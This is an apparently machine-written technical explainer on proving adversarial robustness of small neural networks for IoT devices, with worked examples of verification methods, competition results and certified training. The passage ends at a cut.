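# Proving adversarial robustness for machine learning on constrained IoT devices

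## What a robustness certificate says and what an IoT device can compute

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, would change a machine-learning model's decision. Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model decide wrongly. Most of the work concerns neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as "person" and "no person", and most of it assumes a workstation with a graphics processor. Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as doorbells, parking monitors and industrial sensors, often have only a microcontroller, a cheap single chip with a small memory. Engineers call machine learning at that scale TinyML.

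Small networks have the same weakness as large ones. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) attacked two image classifiers that use 8-bit integers for storage and computation, as microcontroller models usually do. Their attacker has the device for a few hours, sends images over the wire that normally carries the camera's signal, and sees only the predicted class. They trained a copy of the model on 50,000 of these predictions, computed adversarial images against the copy, and fed them to the original. The attack changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 86.1% to 73.4% for a person detector. They also describe, but did not test, a sticker meant to hide a car from a parking monitor and printed clothing meant to hide its wearer from a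 security camera.

### Local robustness

Write F(x) for the class that a model F gives to an input x. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call the model ε-locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

The number ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change that the certificate covers. The definition is hard to verify because it must hold "for every" change within that limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take up to 17 values, which gives up to about 10^3780 possible images around one photograph. That is too many to test one by one, so the statement needs a proof.

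The bars ‖ ‖ stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and the choice of norm affects which changes a certificate covers. For example, a machine monitor might read temperature, humidity and vibration, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker changes the true reading from (0.50, 0.40, 0.70) to (0.53, 0.36, 0.70), so the three changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, here 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. With ε = 0.04, a certificate in ℓ∞ covers this attack, but one in ℓ2 does not. The physical size of a change depends on the scaling. If the temperature sensor spans 50 °C, a change of 0.03 means 1.5 °C.

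An ℓ∞ limit lets every sensor reading change by up to ε, while an ℓ2 limit caps the combined size of all the changes. The gap between them grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is a factor of about 55 for 3,072 colour values. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 limit of 0.141. With colours scaled from 0 to 1, that limit covers an attack that shifts every value only if each shift stays below about 0.0025, or two thirds of one step on the 255 scale. The attack on the microcontroller models used 8 steps. A buyer who saw "certified" in one place and "8/255" in another could easily assume that the proof covers the attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of this mismatch between the proof's norm and the attacker's.

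The sticker falls outside both kinds of limit. It changes only a small patch of the image, but its largest single change is far above any ε that people certify. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) leaves fixed patches out of its survey of verification methods, partly because a proof against one pattern does not carry over to another pattern of similar size.

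### Margins, soundness and completeness

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a competing class. If the machine monitor scores "normal" at 2.1 and "fault" at 1.4, the margin is 0.7. The margin changes as the input varies within the limit, and the decision can flip only where the margin falls to zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certification methods, therefore treat the problem as a minimisation, finding the lowest margin within ε against each competing class. If all these minima are positive, the input is robust.

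A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove robustness, so a method does not need to find the exact minimum. Suppose the true minimum for the monitor's reading is 0.3. A quick method that proves the margin never drops below 0.1 still certifies the reading. A cruder method might prove only that the margin never drops below −0.2, a bound too loose to show that the reading is robust, even though it is.

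The cruder method is sound but incomplete. A sound method never certifies an input that isn't robust, and a complete method certifies every robust input if given enough time. If a complete method finishes without certifying an input, an adversarial example exists, whereas with an incomplete method one may or may not exist. The terminology for errors is inconsistent. Li and colleagues call a wrongly certified input a false positive, but Meng and colleagues call it a false negative because for them the "positive" event is an alarm.

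Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, and every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Meng and colleagues say tool builders therefore usually have to give up one of soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time. Recent tools mostly give up completeness. Approximation is also hard, since Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the distance that a complete method could certify. Exact verification is one of the few areas where a small device is an advantage, because a network that fits on a microcontroller may also be small enough for an exact proof on a workstation.

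Some methods give a weaker kind of soundness. They sample random noise and prove robustness with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, so a small share of their certificates can be wrong by design. This uncertainty comes from the sampling and does not depend on which input the attacker picks.

A certifier based on sound theory can also give false guarantees if its code has a bug. Tobler and colleagues examined an existing certifier whose published theory appeared sound. They trained an ordinary digit-recognition network, with no special protection, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This does not meaningfully change the network's sensitivity, but a bug in the certifier's code made it calculate a far smaller value. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58. Within that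 limit, Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

The usual alternative to a certificate is to attack the model and count how many inputs are still assigned the same class. Engineers call this empirical robustness. It takes little compute, works on any model and often exposes a bad one. But an attack is a search for adversarial examples, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

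*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) shows how an attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Costa and Pinto ran the Square Attack, which adds random square patches to an image and keeps the ones that increase the model's error, against an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 82.3%, which on its own would suggest that the network was fairly robust. But when they tested the same network on adversarial images that the attack had produced against its full-precision version, accuracy fell to 29.9%. Rounding to 8 bits had erased many of the small differences in score that guide the attack, so the direct attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

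Accuracy under attack is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it, while certification gives a lower bound. The standard measure is certified accuracy, which *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) defines as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified distance exceeds the limit ε. Certified accuracy falls as ε grows, and it can't be interpreted without its ε and norm.

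The gap between the two bounds shows how much remains unknown. Tobler and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network for robustness and tested it at an ℓ2 limit of 0.3. Their certifier, whose code they had proved correct, certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test images. A set of attacks failed on 97.46%. The true share of robust images lies between these figures, with 172 images unresolved. This gap is unusually narrow, and it depends on the training. Li and colleagues found that most incomplete methods certify little for networks trained only to resist attacks, even where complete verification shows high robustness. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean a weak network or a weak proof method, and anyone choosing between two products should find out which.

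### Certifying a test set and certifying a live input

Vendors and papers use "certified" for both offline and on-device certification, which serve different needs. Offline certification happens on a workstation before the model ships. Someone tries to certify each input in a labelled test set and reports the certified accuracy. On-device certification happens in the field, where the device classifies a new input and then checks whether it can certify that class.

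A certified accuracy computed offline is statistical evidence about future inputs. The digit network above had a certified accuracy of 95.40% on its 10,000 test images. If future images come from the same source, sampling error puts the long-run figure within about 0.4 percentage points of that. With 500 test images, the uncertainty would be about 1.8 points. The estimate no longer applies if the source changes, for example because an installer has tilted the camera or the lens has fogged. Each individual proof covers only inputs within ε of one test image, and a new camera frame will almost never be that close to any of them.

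An on-device certificate applies to the current input. It doesn't need the true label, because local robustness only requires that the model's prediction stay the same on nearby inputs. Li and colleagues instead define certification against the true label, which works for a test set but not in the field, where the label is unknown. Mangal and colleagues describe the natural use of a certificate, which is to have the model abstain when the check fails. A doorbell might then take another picture, and an industrial controller might switch to a safe state.

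Even when the input has already been attacked, a certificate can show that the attack did not change the decision. Let x₀ be the clean reading and x the reading that the attacker delivers, with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The device sees only x, and certifies it at the limit ε. Since x₀ lies within ε of x, the certificate guarantees that F(x₀) = F(x).

That argument protects the decision only against an attacker who stays within the limit, and it does not make the decision correct. Cullen and colleagues stress that adversarial examples can have certificates too. An attacker who moves the input further than ε can place it well inside the wrong class, where it easily passes the check. They also describe a model that assigns every input to the same class, which is useless even though every input gets a certificate.

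Less silly models have the same problem even when nobody attacks them. The CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues certified at 0.141 gets 57.7% of test images right. Their certifier certified 46.12% of the test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct. So about 22% of the certified decisions were wrong. A device running that network would also have to abstain on more than half of its inputs. (The network is a plain one without the convolutional layers that usually handle images; the best certified CIFAR-10 models, which lack a machine-checked proof of the certifier itself, reach 78.1% at the same limit.)

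Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certification today may amount to security theatre. They also point out that an attacker who can read the certified distance learns where not to look for adversarial examples, and they advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The criticism is right about anyone who treats a certificate as a tamper alarm or a sign of correctness. It does not affect the argument about x and x₀, which holds whenever the attacker is limited to ε. Whether the attacker is limited in this way depends on the sensor and its surroundings, and no calculation on the device can establish it.

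### Memory, power and arithmetic on three kinds of device

Computing a certificate on the device has to fit within the limits of its hardware. The memory, power and size entries below are rough orders of magnitude, so planning for a real device requires the data sheet for the exact board.

| Device class | Memory | Power | Typical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M microcontroller | Tens of kilobytes to about a megabyte of working memory, plus flash storage for the weights | Milliwatts to hundreds of milliwatts | 8-bit image or sound classifier, up to a few hundred kilobytes |
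| Raspberry Pi 4 (single-board computer) | Gigabytes | Several watts | Megabytes to tens of megabytes |
| Jetson Orin Nano (single-board computer with a graphics processor) | Gigabytes, shared with the graphics processor | Around ten watts | Tens to hundreds of megabytes |

The microcontroller and the Raspberry Pi differ more than their sizes suggest. Costa and Pinto describe Cortex-M chips as typically having a single core and no memory-management unit, so they cannot run Linux or the certification tools that researchers write for it. Any program that runs on these chips has to be small and purpose-built.

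The amount of computation a certificate needs depends first on the number of forward passes, or runs of the network on one input. A plain decision takes exactly one. Some certificates also need only one, plus a few extra operations on the scores. Standard randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input and takes a vote, needs 10,000 to 100,000 passes for each input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). In timing their attack, Huckelberry and colleagues put 50,000 queries to the CIFAR-10 model at 3.4 hours on the slowest of their three microcontroller boards and half an hour on the fastest. At those rates, 10,000 passes for a single photograph would take roughly 41 minutes on the slowest board and 6 minutes on the fastest. Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing parallelises almost perfectly across graphics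 processors, but this doesn't help a chip with one core.

The opposite choice can be better when memory is the constraint. Smoothing runs the same network repeatedly, so it needs little memory beyond what holds the model and a counter for each class. Methods that run a range of possible values through the network need far fewer passes, but they must store a lower and an upper bound for each intermediate value, where a plain decision stores one number. On a microcontroller whose working memory is already full of intermediate values, doubling them may rule the method out. Doing the heavy computation beforehand avoids this problem. The digit network of Tobler and colleagues has 216,320 weights, about 0.2 megabytes at one byte each, so it could fit in the flash storage of many microcontrollers. Its sensitivity bounds had to be computed only once, which took 17 minutes on a laptop. The same step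 took 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. After that, checking a decision takes only a handful of comparisons and multiplications per class.

Energy use grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes through the network. If running the network accounts for nearly all of a sensor's consumption, a battery that lasts a year with one pass per decision would last under an hour with 10,000. Few battery-powered devices could certify every input this way, though a device might certify only decisions that open a door or stop a machine.

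Integer arithmetic affects whether a certificate is true as well as how much computation it takes. The theory treats weights and scores as real numbers, but the microcontroller software that Costa and Pinto study represents them with 8 or 16 bits, and even within one layer the inputs, weights and outputs can have different numbers of fractional bits. The rounded network is a different function from the one on the workstation, so a proof about one may not hold for the other. Rounding can also make the check itself wrong if it runs on the device. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues avoids rounding errors by computing with exact fractions of any length, which takes a laptop about 8 milliseconds per decision, including reading and printing the data. A microcontroller version would have to use fixed-size integers, rounding margins down and sensitivity bounds up at every step, so that rounding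 errors could prevent a valid certificate but never produce a false one.

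## Verifying a trained network before it ships

To certify a test input offline, an engineer gives a verification tool the finished network, the input and the limit ε, and the tool computes a lower bound on the margin. Interval bound propagation needs the least computation but gives the loosest bounds. Linear relaxation needs more but gives tighter bounds. Branch and bound and exact encodings can find the true minimum margin given enough time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest run linear relaxation inside branch and bound on a graphics processor.

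A network small enough to verify by hand shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs, two hidden units and a margin m:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

m = h1 − h2 + 0.7

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. At x = (1.0, 0.5), both hidden units equal 0.5 and the margin is 0.7. The attacker may move each input by up to ε = 0.3, so x1 can range from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. The lowest margin in that square is 0.1, so the decision is robust. The verifier must prove that the margin stays above zero throughout the square.

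### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the midpoint goes through as usual. The half-width of the result is the sum of the input half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Write z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x1 + x2 − 1 for the two sums before ReLU. Both have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so both lie between −0.1 and 1.1. ReLU removes the negative part, which leaves h1 and h2 between 0 and 1.1. The lowest margin combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2:

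m ≥ 0 − 1.1 + 0.7 = −0.4

The bound is negative, so it proves nothing, even though the input is robust.

The two worst cases, however, can't happen together. The unit h2 reaches 1.1 only at x = (1.3, 0.8), where h1 is 0.5. The unit h1 falls to 0 only where x1 is no larger than x2, so x1 is at most 0.8 and h2 at most 0.6. Each interval is exact on its own, but separate intervals don't capture the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) gives a short example of this dependency problem: if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The excess accumulates from layer to layer, so it is greatest in deep networks.

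The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, one for the midpoints and one for the half-widths. It is the only method in this section that could plausibly run on a microcontroller. It proves little about ordinary networks, but developers can train a network to keep its interval bounds tight.

### Linear relaxation and CROWN

Linear relaxation preserves the link between h1 and h2 by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that z can take. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and h = 0. Only an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an approximation:

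α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. CROWN, an algorithm published in 2018, sets α to 1 when u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small.

Both units in the example are unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. The margin falls when h1 is low and when h2 is high, so CROWN uses the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2:

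m ≥ z1 − (11/12)·(z2 + 0.1) + 0.7

It then replaces z1 and z2 with their definitions and collects terms:

m ≥ (1/12)·x1 − (23/12)·x2 + 1.525

The right-hand side is lowest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.8, where it equals 0.058 − 1.533 + 1.525 = 0.05. That is positive, so CROWN certifies the input. The bound improves because x1 raises both h1 and h2, and its two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a coefficient of only 1/12.

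Setting the slope α to 11/12 makes the two contributions cancel and raises the bound slightly, to 0.058. The best slope for the margin is therefore not always the one that fits a single ReLU most closely. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for better slopes by gradient ascent. For S-shaped activation functions, *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) proves that choosing the tightest lines neuron by neuron gives the tightest result for the whole network when all the weights are non-negative. The example network, like nearly all real ones, has negative weights, so it does not meet this condition.

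CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden unit. In a deeper network, it gets them by repeating the substitution backwards from each unit to the inputs. If each of these runs covers half the network on average, seven layers of 250 units need the equivalent of nearly 900 forward passes. A graphics processor can do many of these runs at once. Processing a whole layer at a time requires storing 250 × 250 coefficients, which take up 250 kilobytes at four bytes each and would fill the working memory of many microcontrollers.

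Tighter relaxations exist, but they scale badly. Meng and colleagues describe semidefinite programming, which represents ReLU with quadratic constraints. Its running time can grow with the sixth power of the number of hidden units, so doubling that number could multiply the time by 64.

### Branch and bound

If the constant in the margin were 0.62 instead of 0.7, the true minimum would be 0.02 and the input would still be robust. But CROWN's bound would drop to −0.03 and α-CROWN's to −0.022, so neither could certify it.

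Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases that are easier to bound. It picks an unstable unit, here h2, and considers the two sides of its ReLU separately. If z2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the margin is at least 0.62. If z2 ≥ 0, then h2 equals z2 exactly and the upper line is no longer necessary:

m ≥ z1 − z2 + 0.62 = 1.62 − 2·x2 ≥ 0.02

Both cases have a positive bound, so together they prove robustness. The smaller bound is also the true minimum. With the original constant of 0.7, the same split gives exactly 0.1.

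The next table compares the methods on the original network. The last column gives the ε below which each method can certify the input. The true margin reaches zero at ε = 0.35, so no sound method can certify the input beyond that value.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.3 | Certifies for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −0.4 | 0.175 |
| CROWN | 0.05 | 0.317 |
| α-CROWN | 0.058 | 0.322 |
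| Branch and bound, or an exact encoding | 0.1 | 0.35 |

One split was enough here, but a network with k unstable units can need 2^k cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by dropping a case as soon as its bound turns positive. They also stop when they find a real adversarial example, so most tools run an attack first.

Some verifiers split the range of an input instead of a hidden unit. In a toy network from Durand's thesis, halving the range of one input narrows the verifier's estimate of the output range from between 0 and 22 to between 2 and 20. This method suits a machine monitor with three sensor readings, but not a photograph with 3,072 colour values, where halving every range just once would create 2^3072 cases.

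### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

An exact encoding lets a general-purpose solver check robustness. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle logical combinations of arithmetic statements, so the engineer can encode each ReLU as (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z). The engineer then adds the constraint m ≤ 0, and the solver searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints. If it proves that none exists, the original input is robust.

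The two units of the example give four on/off combinations. The lowest margin is 0.1 with both units on or only h2 on, and 1.1 with only h1 on. The units can't both be off, because z1 ≤ 0 would require x2 to be at least 0.7, and z2 ≤ 0 would require it to be at most 0.3. A modern SMT solver records a contradiction like this and skips every later combination that contains it, as does the verifier NeuralSAT.

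Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the same choice with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. In the form that Meng and colleagues give, each ReLU becomes four inequalities:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z + M·d, h ≤ M·(1 − d)

M is a constant at least as large as the maximum absolute value of z, here 1.1. Setting d = 0 forces h = z, and d = 1 forces h = 0. The solver first lets d take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, and then branches on d where necessary.

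A large M makes the linear program's bound weak. With M = 1.1 everywhere, the margin is only −0.15. Using −l = 0.1 in the third inequality and keeping u = 1.1 in the fourth recovers CROWN's upper line and gives a margin of 0.058. Bounds that take little compute are therefore useful even to exact methods. For example, the verifier α,β-CROWN computes tight bounds with α-CROWN before it passes a small network to a MILP solver.

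Deciding whether the margin can reach zero within the limit is NP-complete, so probably no exact method will be fast on every network. The problem is in NP because a proposed solution that states which units are on can be checked quickly by solving a linear program.

It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, which is an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5). Then build the margin from two kinds of term:

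- For each clause, one unit computes how badly the clause fails. For "a or not b or c" it is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- For each variable x, two units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

No term is negative, so the terms sum to zero only at an input that satisfies the whole formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

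NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and small networks are often much easier to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds per network. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLU units, which gives about 10^90 combinations of active and inactive units. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the tool PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 46 properties.

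### What the tools solved in 2026

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which keeps large benchmarks from dominating the total.

The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the thirteen tools used the g5 machine, which has 32 virtual processor cores, 128 GB of main memory and a graphics processor with 24 GB. Its main memory is more than 100,000 times that of a large microcontroller.

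*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems and had also won the year before. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points. PyRAT followed with 1,814 points and NeuralSAT with 1,726.

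The results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show how far size matters:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins, remaining life of a machine part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| MalBeWare, malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
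| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 905,000–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The Collins networks are the closest to an IoT application. They take a time series from sensors on a mechanical component and estimate how long the component will last. At one byte per weight, they would fit on many microcontrollers. Seven tools solved all 62 verification problems for these networks.

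Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, however. The vision transformers are smaller than most of the Collins networks, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved. They contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a CROWN-like method could certify easily. VGG-16 is about a thousand times larger than a typical microcontroller model, but some of its properties are easier to verify because the attacker can change only one pixel.

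The traffic-sign result matters more for constrained devices because it shows that a network that uses less memory and energy is not necessarily easier to verify. These networks save both by restricting weights or activations to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, and no tool settled the other nine.

Even networks trained for certification can be slow to verify. For another benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It timed out on 2,994 of them, or 5%. On the worst network, it timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 test images, which would take more than 16 days if run one after another. Kaulen reports certified accuracies of 66.0% for one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and 35.5% for another at ε = 8/255, the same perturbation limit as in the attack on microcontroller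 models.

The results of SuperSimple, a simpler entry without branch and bound, show how much that technique contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if they fail. It needs neither a graphics processor nor a commercial licence. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner proved 1,982. On the malware networks it proved 120 of the 121 properties that the winner proved, but on ACAS Xu only 54 of 139. Someone with an ordinary workstation could reasonably start with this kind of tool and use branch and bound on the inputs it leaves unresolved.

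### Wrong answers and rounding

On a benchmark of small sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones. It earned 9,630 points for the correct answers, lost 12,900 to the penalty for incorrect ones, and ended with a score of zero. In the whole main track, Vibecheck and PyRAT gave no incorrect answers, and the winner gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from standard attacks.

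These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, because the organisers penalise both. A tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a bug that spoiled the counterexamples it had found. A tool with no recorded errors may still produce unsound proofs. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound tool.

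Rounding makes it harder to tell which answers are wrong. Both the verifier and the program that checks its counterexamples use floating-point numbers with limited precision. Earlier contests therefore let a counterexample miss its constraints by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the example network at ε = 0.3495, the lowest margin is 0.001, and a tool can prove robustness. A tolerance of 0.001 on the inputs would let x2 reach 0.8505, where the margin is −0.001, so another tool could submit that point as a valid counterexample.

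The 2026 rules no longer allow any tolerance on the inputs. The organisers run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but a rival's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so the verdict can still depend on the software when the margin is very close to zero. For instance, the example network's smallest margin at ε = 0.35 is exactly zero, and adding the numbers in a different order could put the computed value slightly above or below zero.

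Anyone judging a certificate should therefore ask for the proven lower bound on the margin as well as the verdict. A bound of 0.05 leaves room for rounding error that a bound of 0.0000001 does not. It also helps to know whether the verifier accounts for its own rounding. PyRAT's developers say it does on an ordinary processor, but Meng and colleagues found only a few papers that considered the problem. Checking the result with a second tool is also useful, because the contest can expose a false proof only when someone finds a counterexample. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

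### WiNR, a verifier for smart IoT devices

*Efficient Robustness Verification of the Deep Neural Networks for Smart IoT Devices* (2022) presents WiNR, a verifier designed with IoT devices in mind. WiNR replaces each activation function with linear bounds and solves the resulting linear program. In tests on images of clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, it handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in under a minute per input, "with a 6.28% probability of false positive on average".

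The abstract does not define that last figure. WiNR is unsound if the figure counts wrongly certified inputs, as in Li and colleagues' usage, but merely incomplete if it counts false alarms, as in Meng and colleagues' usage.

WiNR's 6.28% very likely measures false alarms. Linear bounds cover every output that the network can produce, plus some that it can't, so a correct implementation can reject a robust input but cannot certify a non-robust one. In the example network with the constant 0.62, the linear program finds its lowest margin, −0.022, at x = (0.8, 0.8), which looks like an adversarial example. But the real network gives a margin of 0.02 on that input, and its decision does not change. If so, WiNR's certificates are valid, but this is an inference from the method, and a buyer should get the developers to confirm it. The buyer should also ask what the percentage is a share of, since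 6.28% of all inputs and 6.28% of the rejected ones are very different error rates.

WiNR is reasonably fast for offline work. At one minute each, 10,000 test images would take about a week on one machine, or about four hours on forty. A minute is far too long for a doorbell or a machine controller that has to decide immediately, and a microcontroller would need much longer.

### Where the computation runs

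Apart from interval bounds, these methods are best run on a workstation or rented server, because microcontrollers lack the memory and speed for them. A Jetson board could run CROWN on a small network, but branch and bound would be a poor choice for live decisions because its running time is unpredictable. It can take two seconds on one photograph and more than a thousand on another from the same camera.

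After testing, the device only has to run the network. It doesn't use the proofs, because they cover the test inputs, not live ones. The integer version of the network that runs on the chip needs a separate proof.

When a network has only a few inputs, offline verification can cover wide ranges of them instead of a small area around one reading. The ACAS Xu properties do this for five inputs. Another benchmark in the contest checks safety conditions across the entire range of a control system's two to six state variables, and three tools solved all 12 of its problems. A similar proof for a machine monitor could guarantee that the network outputs "fault" whenever the temperature reading is above 0.8 and the vibration reading is above 0.7. If an attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.05, this proof protects every case in which the true temperature is above 0.85 and the true vibration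 is above 0.75. It applies to live inputs and requires no extra computation on the device. A few ranges like these can't describe "all images that contain a person", so a camera that needs a certificate for each new frame has to compute it on the device.

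## Training small networks that can be certified

Verification tools prove little about a network trained without verification in mind. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested CIFAR-10 networks built with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image and trains on the result. At ε = 2/255, one network classified 88.23% of clean test images correctly and 73.26% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Branch-and-bound verification, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At 8/255, another network classified 41.62% correctly under attack, but the verifier certified no images.

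An ordinarily trained network starts from a worse position, because many of its inputs aren't robust at all. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. For an image of class y, with margin m_i over each other class i, this is

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−m_i)), summed over all i ≠ y

The loss depends only on the margins at the training images. A network can therefore reach a low loss with large weights that cancel at those images. A small change to the input can undo the cancellation, and even where it holds, a verifier that bounds each unit separately can't detect it. Large weights also widen the range of each hidden unit, so more units are unstable and branch and bound has more cases to split.

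### The interval-bound loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss that any input within ε of the training image can produce. Finding that worst loss exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so certified training minimises an upper bound on it. Interval bound propagation gives a lower bound b_i on each margin for all inputs within ε, and the interval-bound loss is

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ e^(−b_i))

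L_IBP is an upper bound on the true loss, and lowering it raises the b_i towards the positive values that certify an image. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) uses a slightly looser form, which replaces −b_i with the highest possible score of class i minus the lowest possible score of class y.

In the example network at x = (1.0, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, the margin is 0.7, its true minimum is 0.1 and its interval bound is −0.4. The ordinary loss is then ln(1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.40, the true worst loss is 0.64, and the interval-bound loss is 0.91. Now compare a simpler network with margin

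m = 1.7 − 2·ReLU(x2)

The simpler network gives the same margin as the example network wherever both of the example network's hidden units are on. Its margin at x is still 0.7, and its lowest margin in the square is still 0.1. But its interval bound is also 0.1, because x2 enters only once, so there is no dependency between terms for the interval calculation to ignore. The two networks have the same ordinary loss and the same true worst loss, but L_IBP is 0.91 for the example network and 0.64 for the simpler one. Interval training therefore favours simpler networks like this one. Because this network ignores x1, it makes more mistakes if the data depend on x1, which is the basic reason that certified training lowers clean accuracy.

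In practice, the loosest bounds have trained the best networks, although one would expect tighter bounds such as CROWN's to do better. De Palma attributes this to a smoother and more continuous loss, which gradient descent can follow more easily. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies interval bounds as the core of all the recent leading methods.

### Raising ε gradually

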